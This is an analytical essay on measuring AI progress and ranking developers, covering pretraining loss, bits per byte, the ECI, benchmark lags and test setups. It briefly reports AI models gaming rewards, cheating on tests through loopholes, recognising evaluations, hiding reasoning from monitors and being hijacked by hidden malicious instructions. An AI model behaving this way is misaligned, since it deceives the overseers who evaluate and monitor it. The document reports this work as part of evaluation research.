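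GPT-4.5 shows the problem with a limit on pretraining loss. If developers had agreed not to go below 0.89, OpenAI could have released o3 but not GPT-4.5, although o3 scores 12 points higher. GPT-4.5 was a very large model that many people found disappointing when it came out in February 2025. According to an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

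*Epoch AI*, a page of notes on that organisation, explains that Anthropic's version of the index adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and that its capability scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Outsiders can't check the exact gaps. A different mix of tests might bring GPT-4.5 closer to o3, but it is much less likely to erase the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

Pachocki had already conceded the general point. Mint's *Explained* quotes the original post's list of the metric's weaknesses, which includes the fact that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. So the dispute is mostly about how much weight to give pretraining loss relative to other measurements.

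The figures suggest that capability has at least two separate inputs. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lack the long reasoning of o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scores higher, as Pachocki would expect. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, and reinforcement learning accounts for much of o3's gain. Kaplan, quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), says that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities but no upper bound. At a loss of about 0.90, one model scored 127 and another, trained with more reinforcement learning, scored 149.

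By thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, there was little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI developed reasoning models during those years, but someone who tracked only pretraining loss would have thought it was making no progress. This counts against the claim that one quantity drives all progress, at least if that quantity is supposed to be pretraining loss.

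### What a limit on loss would encourage

Pretraining loss may work well as a research measure but become unreliable when it is used to rank developers or set limits. Kaplan argues that loss is easy to manipulate and cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people make it a target. Developers ranked by loss would want a low one and could train on text that resembled the test. If a limit were set on how low the loss could go, they would want it to look high and could leave such text out of pretraining and add it later.

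Developers could also obey the limit by pretraining a weaker model and then giving it much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this the more dangerous route, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase the reward instead of doing the task. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes a further problem that Anthropic raised in its reply: laboratories could use the waiting time to find better ways of training.

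Anthropic has some evidence that larger pretrained models behave better. In its automated tests of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the models scored as follows, from smallest to largest: Claude Haiku 5.5 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. But Kaplan warns that newer models are also better at recognising when they are being tested, which may partly explain the larger models' better scores.

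Kaplan accepts part of one argument for Pachocki's side. A stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which makes the reasoning harder to monitor. Claude Mythos 5.1 is also better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning when asked to. If two models have the same capability score, the one with the lower loss might therefore be harder to supervise, and a capability index alone would not show the difference. Kaplan answers that separate monitoring models can grow along with the models they watch and still catch particular kinds of misconduct, such as breaking out of a test environment.

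In place of a single threshold, Kaplan proposes several measures together:

- a capability score taken after all training, such as the ECI
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research
- outside auditors who work inside the laboratories
- a waiting period before a developer uses a new frontier model to build its successor.

This list would be harder to game than one number, and it would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. But it brings back the difficulties of composite indices, and it includes no rule for cases where the measures conflict.

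### Tokenizers and bits per byte

Loss is harder to compare between developers than between successive models from one company, because it is an average per token and developers split text into tokens differently. One developer's tokenizer, the program that does the splitting, might treat "unpredictable" as a single token, while another's splits it into "un", "predict" and "able". After "un" and "predict", the last piece is easy to guess, so the second tokenizer gives a lower average loss even though the model understands the text no better. *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, a set of study notes, points out that you can reduce perplexity just by changing the size of the vocabulary.

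Bits per byte removes this effect. A byte is a unit of computer storage, and an ordinary English letter takes up one. Instead of dividing the total penalty by the number of tokens, the tester divides it by the number of bytes, which is the same for everybody:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

The factor ln 2, about 0.693, converts natural logarithms into bits. Suppose two developers test their models on the same 1,000 bytes of text.

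| | Developer X | Developer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Total penalty | 225 | 200 |
| Bits per byte | 0.32 | 0.29 |

X's model has the lower loss per token, but Y's model predicts the text better, so a ranking by published loss would have put them in the wrong order.

Soon after Pachocki's post, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced that its model MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819, about the same as that of the pretrained model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two numbers are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's private test text. In the statement, which thezvi reproduces, Suleyman called this access a special case and said that other comparisons might need bits per byte and different test texts.

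Anthropic's curve has no such link to OpenAI's, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Kaplan therefore compares only the shapes of the two curves. Comparing their lowest points can't show which company is ahead.

Even bits per byte can't correct for differences in training data. A model trained on a lot of code will predict OpenAI's code well, however badly it predicts medical text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, faced this problem when they trained small models with the methods and public datasets of different years. Because the training data varied, they couldn't compare the models by loss on a fixed text, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. At the small scale they studied, data improvements between 2019 and 2025 made training 12 times as efficient, while improvements in model design made it 3.7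 times as efficient. If the same holds for the largest models, better data is the main source of progress in pretraining, and changes in data are also what makes loss hardest to compare.

### The faster fall since early 2026

Comparisons within one company's series are safer. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two connected straight lines to data on 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

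Going from 0.76 to 0.69, which is in the middle of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities, would take five to six months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one.

The ratio of seven is less certain than the change of direction, because its denominator is very small. If the true earlier rate had been 0.04 a year instead of 0.022, the acceleration would have been about fourfold. Loss also fell very unevenly in the earlier period, by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only about 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3.

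A change of tokenizer may have made progress before 2026 look slower than it was. OpenAI moved to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. Larger vocabularies tend to produce longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so without a correction GPT-4o would look worse relative to GPT-4 than it was. That could exaggerate the acceleration, but it couldn't produce the fall since February unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

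The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. thezvi thinks this unlikely but possible, and OpenAI admits that the held-out sample is small. Cotra and Denain discuss what further data would help. Results on a second text, such as scientific articles, would be especially useful because they would show whether the models had become better at prediction in general or mainly at predicting code.

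A sevenfold faster fall in loss also doesn't imply sevenfold faster progress in ability, because equal differences in loss needn't mean equal differences in anything else. Part of the reason is that the floor, the loss that remains because some of the text is unpredictable, is unknown. Suppose the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.6. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 then removed 0.08 of a removable 0.39, or 21%, while a step from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 0.06 of 0.16, or 38%. If the floor is 0.3, the same two steps are 12% and 13%. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller gains in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

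Loss and capability scores show progress speeding up at different times. Epoch AI dated the acceleration in the best ECI scores to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. Reasoning models raised the ECI without affecting the loss, which responded instead to the improvements of 2026 that began in pretraining. OpenAI attributes those improvements mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to AI systems doing the research.

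### Whether loss could rank developers

For models from one developer, with the same tokenizer and the same test text, loss is probably the best available measure of progress in pretraining. Unlike benchmark scores, it doesn't saturate at 100%, and it registers improvements long before anyone knows how they will be useful. But it measures how well a model predicts text, and a good predictor of human writing also has to predict people's mistakes. Google DeepMind researchers, cited by PYMNTS, also say that a low score doesn't prove accuracy.

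Comparing several developers by pretraining loss would require an agreed private text, which an outside body could hold, and results in bits per byte. This would give a complete order of pretrained models. But the order would depend on the choice of text, much as the order in an index depends on its weights, even though no explicit weights would be published. Suppose X's model needs 0.30 bits per byte on code and 0.50 on medical articles, while Y's needs 0.36 and 0.44. If 80% of the text is code and the rest is medical articles, X's model ranks first, with 0.34 against 0.38. If the proportions are reversed, Y's model ranks first, with 0.42 against 0.46.

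A ranking by pretraining loss would also leave out the effects of later training. Microsoft's 0.819 is good evidence that its pretraining had reached roughly the level of GPT-5.6 Sol's, at least for predicting OpenAI's code. Whether Microsoft can make that model as good as Sol at programming or assisting with research depends on its reinforcement learning, which accounted for a 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 at almost the same loss.

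## How large a lead is

A ranking of AI systems is enough to tell us which one is ahead, but we can only say that it is far ahead, or that the gap has doubled, if we also have a measure on which equal differences mean the same thing at every point on the scale. No common measure of AI capability, including pretraining loss, is known to have this property.

### Order, distance and ratio

Statisticians sort scales by the comparisons they support:

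| Scale | What it can show | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Who is ahead | Places in a race, where second place may be a second or an hour behind first |
| Interval | How far ahead | Degrees Celsius, where 20 to 30 is the same rise as 30 to 40 |
| Ratio | How many times as much | Weight, where 60 kg is twice 30 kg |

Celsius is not a ratio scale, because its zero is the freezing point of water, so a room at 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as one at 10. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the two rooms are at 293 and 283, a difference of less than 4%.

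Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no current measure gives an interval scale of AI capability. Without one, nobody can properly say whether progress is speeding up or whether a new model was a big or small step.

In this argument, a test score measures performance on the test, which serves as a proxy for the ability we care about. People with higher scores usually have more of that ability. A pupil who gets six out of ten questions right on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but nobody would conclude that the first pupil is 50% better. The size of a lead carries over from score to ability only when the score measures performance nearly exactly and performance reflects ability nearly exactly, as in sprinting. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional.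 Football has no comparable measure, so we can't say how many times better Zinedine Zidane was than an average professional.

### What the common measures can show

**Benchmark scores** form a ratio scale if we only care about the number of correct answers. As measures of ability, they give little more than a ranking, because the value of an extra point depends on the task. An autopilot that gives the right control inputs 98% of the time is about as useless as one that does so 90% of the time, and nearly all the value comes from the last fraction of a percent. For a system that proposes scientific breakthroughs, going from 0% to 1% could matter more than all later gains.

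**Win-based ratings**, such as those in chess, do have a real unit. A lead of 100 points gives the stronger player about a 64% chance of winning, whether the two are beginners or masters. But the unit measures only the chance of winning. Lewis gives the example of two job applicants, one 10% more productive than the other. An employer who can detect small differences will nearly always hire the better one, and a careless employer will choose almost at random. The same difference in productivity can therefore produce a large or small gap in "wins", depending on the employer.

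The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) uses a similar scale, but rates models by the tasks they solve instead of by comparisons with each other. Each additional 200 points triples the odds that a model solves a given task. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and China's DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. That is a meaningful lead on this kind of task, but it doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is 12 times as capable.

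Distances on the ECI depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes between capability and score. On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, the steps from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% represent equal gains in capability. If the relationship were a straight line, the last step would be less than a third as large as the first. The two shapes fit the data almost equally well. According to Lewis, a straight line with flat ends accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores and the S-shaped curve for 86.4%.

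Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, because other reasonable curves would give much the same picture. A more serious problem is that the ECI uses the same curve shape for every benchmark, only shifted and stretched. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles and science questions should share a shape. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

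An early version of the ECI surprised its builders by putting the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at possibly twice the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people had found the newer step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change feel smaller, or that the estimates for the oldest models were unreliable. Lewis argues that the distances come from the ECI model's assumptions, so there was no reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

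Differences in **time horizon** give strange results when read as differences in capability. This is true even though time horizons look like the best candidate for a ratio scale, since a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so one model update would count as more progress than all earlier AI development. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but any quantity that keeps doubling will produce comparisons like this.

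Lewis also found that each extra 6 percentage points on METR's full set of tasks goes with roughly one doubling of the horizon. Here are four invented models that follow this rule:

| Model | Tasks completed | Gain | Time horizon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | | 1 hour | |
| Second | 66% | 6 points | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Third | 72% | 6 points | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Fourth | 78% | 6 points | 8 hours | 4 hours |

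The four models improve steadily when measured by tasks completed, but when measured by time horizon, each step is twice as large as the one before. Nothing in the data makes either column the true measure of capability. Lewis prefers to count tasks completed, because the time people need also seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A child may need many times as long as an adult to work out 7 × 8, but we wouldn't say the adult is that many times better at mathematics.

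### Tests built around current models

People design benchmarks to distinguish between models that exist now or will exist soon. Benchmarks therefore change as models do, which can distort the apparent pace of progress.

The ECI could keep rising in a straight line even if AI progress were slowing down. This could happen if each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, so that a small improvement produced a large rise in score. The statistical model is supposed to correct for this by estimating each benchmark's steepness, but the correction assumes that all the curves have the same shape.

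Lewis thinks this might explain why the ECI sped up in 2024. Reasoning models appeared that year, and so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which those models were good at. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. METR's time horizon similarly joins a set of very short software tasks to a set of longer ones, and progress sped up at about the point where models moved from one set to the other. If this explanation is right, the two measures agree partly because they have the same flaw.

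As Lewis admits, this evidence is far from conclusive. A real acceleration would look the same if the benchmarks also happened to get steeper. Recalculating the ECI using only benchmarks older than the models being scored would be a useful check. If the acceleration disappeared, the case for a measurement error would be much stronger, though leaving out so many scores could also hide a real change.

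### How much of the criticism to accept

One commenter on Lewis's essay replied that nearly everyone who works on these measures already agrees. Epoch AI says, on a page comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5, that there is "no single, objective measure of long-term AI improvements". But according to Lewis, Epoch also treats the ECI as linear in capability, or at least in how impressive a model is, and treats changes in the ECI's trend as real changes in the pace of progress.

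Another commenter pointed out that even temperature isn't simple. Different thermometers give slightly different readings between the points at which their makers calibrate them, and changing the temperature by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than in a warm room. Scientists still arrived at a useful scale. Lewis hopes AI researchers may do the same, but notes that thermometers gave roughly similar readings, while one chart of AI progress is a straight line and another is an exponential curve.

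Lewis prefers economic measures, because the amount people will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier post, also treats benchmarks that estimate real-world quantities as more trustworthy. Economic measures are not a safe guide to the future either. A commenter calculated that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its current rate, it would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

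The criticism still allows some comparisons of distance. Lewis accepts that we can sometimes see that one gap is larger than another, for example, that the United States is much closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. The gap between GPT-4 and today's best models is likewise larger than the gap between the two best models.

Comparing gaps within a narrow range of scores is also safer than comparing them across years. If the true scale is a smoothly stretched version of the ECI, the stretching will be almost the same at 158 as at 160, so a four-point gap there is still about twice a two-point gap. The stretching could be very different at 125. Claims that today's lead is larger than the lead in 2023 therefore need much more support than claims about which of today's leads is larger, and claims about order alone need the least.

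### Stating a lead in months

The usual way to avoid these problems is to state a lead as the time since the leader first reached the follower's present score. Suppose the leader first scored 145 in May, and by September the leader has reached 150 and the follower 145. The follower is 5 points and four months behind.

The number of months depends only on the order of the scores. If a better theory of capability changed scores of 140, 145 and 150 to 140, 142 and 150, the gap would grow from 5 points to 8, but the leader would still have reached the follower's level in May. Lewis's main objection therefore doesn't apply to a lag in months, although the lag still depends on which tests go into the score.

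Its size also depends on how fast the leader is moving:

| Leader's pace | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 5 | 4 |
| 30 points a year | 5 | 2 |
| 30 points a year | 10 | 4 |

A lead can grow in points while staying the same in months. If the leader speeds up from 15 to 30 points a year and the follower stays four months behind, the gap doubles from 5 points to 10. Epoch AI estimates that the pace of the best models did nearly double, from about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 to 15 after it. An 8-point gap was worth about a year at the old pace and a little over six months at the new one.

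A lag in months measures how long ago the leader had the follower's current score. In the example, the leader was at 145 four months ago, but the follower could take more or less than four months to reach 150. If it gained 10 points a year, it would take six months.

### How the lag varies by task

In April 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, at roughly the level of GPT-5. On the tests DeepSeek reported, the model was only about two months behind. CAISI is part of a government that competes with China, but its figure is more credible than the developer's own because it chose its tests before seeing the results and used some that are not public.

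The eight-month figure is an average of very different results. All scores in the table are percentages. Claude Opus 4.6 came out eleven weeks before DeepSeek V4, and GPT-5.5 one day before.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (coding, public) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
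| PortBench (coding, private) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (computer security) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

DeepSeek V4 had already passed Opus 4.6 in competition mathematics but was far behind it in computer security. The mathematics result is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three models are close to the maximum score. In coding, DeepSeek was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test but 34 points behind on the private one.

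### When the follower learns from the leader

A lag means something different if the follower progressed partly by copying. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, compares AI developers to racing cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Companies that are a few months behind can train on the leader's outputs (distillation), adopt methods the leader has shown to work, and buy training data more cheaply once it is no longer new.

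ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't distil American models. The larger figure draws on work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which calculated that the leading US companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, that this should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cancels about half of that lead. The evidence on distillation is scarce, so that share is a rough guess.

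If this is even roughly right, a short lag doesn't mean that the follower is about to overtake the leader. A company that keeps up by learning from the leader will have less to learn as it gets closer, and would have to do more of the work itself to get ahead. The lag shows how soon other companies have a similar product, but it is a poor measure of how fast they could advance alone.

### Seventeen changes at the top

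OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times by the summer of 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, by Epoch AI's count.

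These figures depend only on the order of the models, so Lewis's criticism of distances doesn't affect them. But the order at the top is uncertain, because at 15 points a year the best score rises by only about 2 points in seven weeks, which is less than the usual margin of error for one model.

For example, ProPakistani, a Pakistani news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro on the ECI in June 2026, by 161 points to 160. A later table from Epoch AI has GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Fable 5 at 161.0, so by those figures Fable 5 never led. ECI scores can change whenever new data are added, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that the index now included seven more benchmarks.

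The number of changes also depends on how companies schedule their releases. A developer that splits one large improvement into five small releases can take the lead more often without making more progress. Some changes are between two models from the same developer, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro took over from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in Epoch AI's table. The exact count of 17 therefore means little, but the turnover is good evidence that no released model has stayed far ahead for long since early 2024.

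### American and Chinese models

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap was largest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, because a lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model.

In December 2025, for example, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at 145.3. Epoch AI treats models within one point of each other as equal, and the first American model more than a point above Qwen3-Max was OpenAI's o3, at 146.8, from April 2025. China was therefore about eight months behind. If Epoch AI treated models within two points as equal, o3 would have tied with Qwen3-Max, and the lag would have been two or three months shorter. The plausible range for Qwen3-Max's score, from 140 to 153, was wider than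 its gap to the best American model.

Epoch AI and CAISI used different methods and partly different tests, and both found that China was well over half a year behind at the latest date each covered. Their results are fairly strong evidence that American models were ahead and that the lag in released models was more than a few weeks, but they don't establish whether it was six months or nine. They also exclude models that companies have built but not released, for which ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead.

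Both estimates also predate the newest Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, seven days after GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Fable 5, and at face value its benchmark results matched theirs. The blogger scaling01 disputes that it had caught up in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* DeepSeek V4's results are another reason for caution, since its lag was four times as long on CAISI's tests as on those its developer reported.

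### Open-weight and closed models

When Artificial Analysis moved its index from version 4.3 to version 5 in October 2026, the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. That counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its weights were not yet out. The best model that anyone could download scored 32, 26 points behind the leader.

The change from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5 shows that open-weight models did relatively worse on the new, mostly private mix of tests. It doesn't show that the gap quadrupled or that these models fell behind that month, because a point is a different unit in each version. Epoch AI also describes a pattern in which open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. The 3-point gap probably understated how far behind they were.

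Epoch AI also measures this gap in months. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models were three months and about 7 ECI points behind. For January to May 2026 it found a lag of four months and 8 points. The later estimate counts an open-weight model as caught up if it could plausibly be as good as the older closed model. If its estimated score must be higher than the closed model's, the lag is six months. Changing the rule therefore shifts the lag by two months, twice the apparent change since October, so the two estimates are weak evidence that the gap has grown.

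## What it means for a developer to lead, and what depends on it

Scores and lags compare models, but people who talk about a lead usually mean a company or a country. They may have any of seven things in mind:

| Sense of "leading" | What the leader has | Leader in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best on every test | A model that dominates all the others | Nobody |
| Top of an index | The highest composite score | Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic and OpenAI level on the ECI |
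| Best at one task | The highest score on that task | Varies with the task |
| First past a threshold | A model that reached a defined level of ability before any other | Unclear, because companies define their own thresholds |
| Best unreleased model | The strongest system in any laboratory | Not publicly known |
| Best for the price | Models that no rival beats on both score and cost | OpenAI at most price levels, on the Artificial Analysis index |
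| Fastest at AI research | The quickest progress towards better AI | Not publicly known |

### The leading models in late 2026

In November Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the Intelligence Index with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra second with 62, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. A day later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which scored slightly higher than Carbon.

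Fable 5.2 isn't the best model on every test, even among Anthropic's models. thezvi lists several benchmarks on which the older and smaller Opus 5.5 scored higher, including ProgramBench (91.2% to 85.6%). Opus also kept its lead on two tests of office work in which a judge evaluates the finished document.

Artificial Analysis rated OpenAI's Astra above Fable at building interactive 3D scenes, by 1,318 to 1,271, and scored it slightly higher on a trial version of a robotics test, by 79 to 75. OpenAI calls Astra the best model in the world for scientists, and independent results support this for one kind of science. Astra leads Terminal-Bench-Science, in which models carry out research tasks on a computer, but Fable leads CritPt v2, which consists of hard physics problems. A biologist with data to analyse and a theoretical physicist could reasonably choose different models.

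Indices of ability also leave out how honestly a model gets its results. In December the AI safety start-up Gray Swan published a tracker that measures, among other things, how often agents exploit a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 across 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon were best at resisting hidden malicious instructions. Within 15 attacks, such instructions took control of them in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases.

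Another test of cheating, CheatBench, had a different leader. The non-profit Center for AI Safety published it in October, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. These results predate the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, so they don't conflict with Gray Swan's. But Opus cheated nearly three times as often on CheatBench as on Gray Swan's test, so these rates depend heavily on which temptations the testers include.

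OpenAI had the strongest position on price in mid-November. Its models made up most of the Pareto frontier when Artificial Analysis plotted index scores against cost per task, and the only other developers with models on it were Anthropic and Meta. GPT-6.2 Sol matched the score of September's GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost.

List prices are a poor guide to these costs. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives the same price for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Yet OpenAI reports that Astra did the professional tasks in Agents' Last Exam at 5% of Fable's cost, so most of the difference must come from the number of tokens each model used. Running a model at higher effort can even cost less. On the puzzle environments of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort,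 because at maximum effort it needed fewer moves to solve each game.

A lead on price can also change without any change to the models. Google charged half price for Gemini 4 Carbon until the end of November. At full price, the typical chat task that cost 5 cents on Arena's chart would cost about 10 cents, still less than Fable's 24.

Leading can also mean being first past a threshold. This sense comes from developers' safety frameworks, which define levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level requires. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, a first for one of its models. GPT-6.2 Astra then became its first public model with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI development (InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026)). But OpenAI rates its own models on its own scale, so the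 ratings show when OpenAI passed a level but not whether Anthropic or Google had a model that would have passed it earlier.

Comparing the speed of AI research is harder still, because METR's estimate for Anthropic measures something different from OpenAI's figures for its own agents. A company could do well on one measure and badly on the other, and neither company has published both. A reader of the blog run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested that outsiders write a survey for laboratories to give their engineers. If several companies used it, their answers would at least be comparable, although people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

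### How the test setup can change the leader

On ARC-AGI-3, either Anthropic or OpenAI comes first, depending on the software around the model:

| Model | Standard setup | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Most of these figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a report on the results that the benchmark's organisers released on 4 December. Fable's score with an adapter is from November, when Fable scored 79% on the standard setup.

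In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it keeps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that an adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. With adapters, all three models score so close to the maximum that the test hardly separates them. In the standard setup, their scores span 31 points, but part of that spread may reflect how well each model works from its own notes rather than how well it solves puzzles.

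The companies had already argued about this in July. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the official software, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI then ran Sol with two settings from its own API and got 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, ruled out software made specially for the test but accepted general settings that every customer can use, as long as the company reports the settings and the cost.

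Software made for the test can have an even larger effect. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote each game's rules as a program, checked the program against what happened, and used it to plan. Without any change to the models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95%, compared with 13% before. The team reran low-scoring games on a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which raised the totals somewhat. Even so, the software mattered far more than the choice between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's.

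*Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a guide to launch announcements, bets that small changes to a model's settings, the software around it and the scoring method would reorder the top five on most benchmarks. Nobody has tested that across many benchmarks, but on ARC-AGI-3 a single change replaced the leader.

Which setup is better depends on the purpose. Common software is better for testing which model reasons best under equal conditions, though it can handicap a model trained to rely on features the software lacks. A customer who will use the product with its adapter should look at the score with the adapter.

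Conditions can also differ within one published comparison, as with Astra's 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. The leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which Fable's safeguards passed the work to another model. The missing tasks alone are unlikely to explain Astra's lead unless Fable scored about 25% or less on the other 113, since even full marks on all nine would not otherwise close the gap.

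In July, the tester and the developer differed much more on coding. The independent leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, which uses real software problems, ranked GPT-5.4 first with 59.1%. Anthropic, using its own tools, reported 80.3% for Fable 5 on the same tasks. The leaderboard didn't yet list Fable 5, so TechCentral gave first place to OpenAI.

### Why developers are harder to rank than models

A developer's most expensive model isn't always its best. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 when Anthropic's larger Fable models were at around 20%. Someone ranking companies has to decide whether to use one model from each company for all tests or each company's best model on each test. The second rule favours companies that release many specialised models, and customers benefit only if they know which model to use for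 each job.

Even one product may contain more than one model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, the product passed about 8% of tasks, mostly scientific questions, to Claude Opus 4.8 because a safeguard had flagged them. The top score on the index therefore came from two models, and Fable 5 might have scored higher without its safeguards.

Public rankings also exclude models that companies keep to themselves or offer only to selected customers. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards than Fable, only to organisations it has verified. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and PYMNTS reports that the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox.

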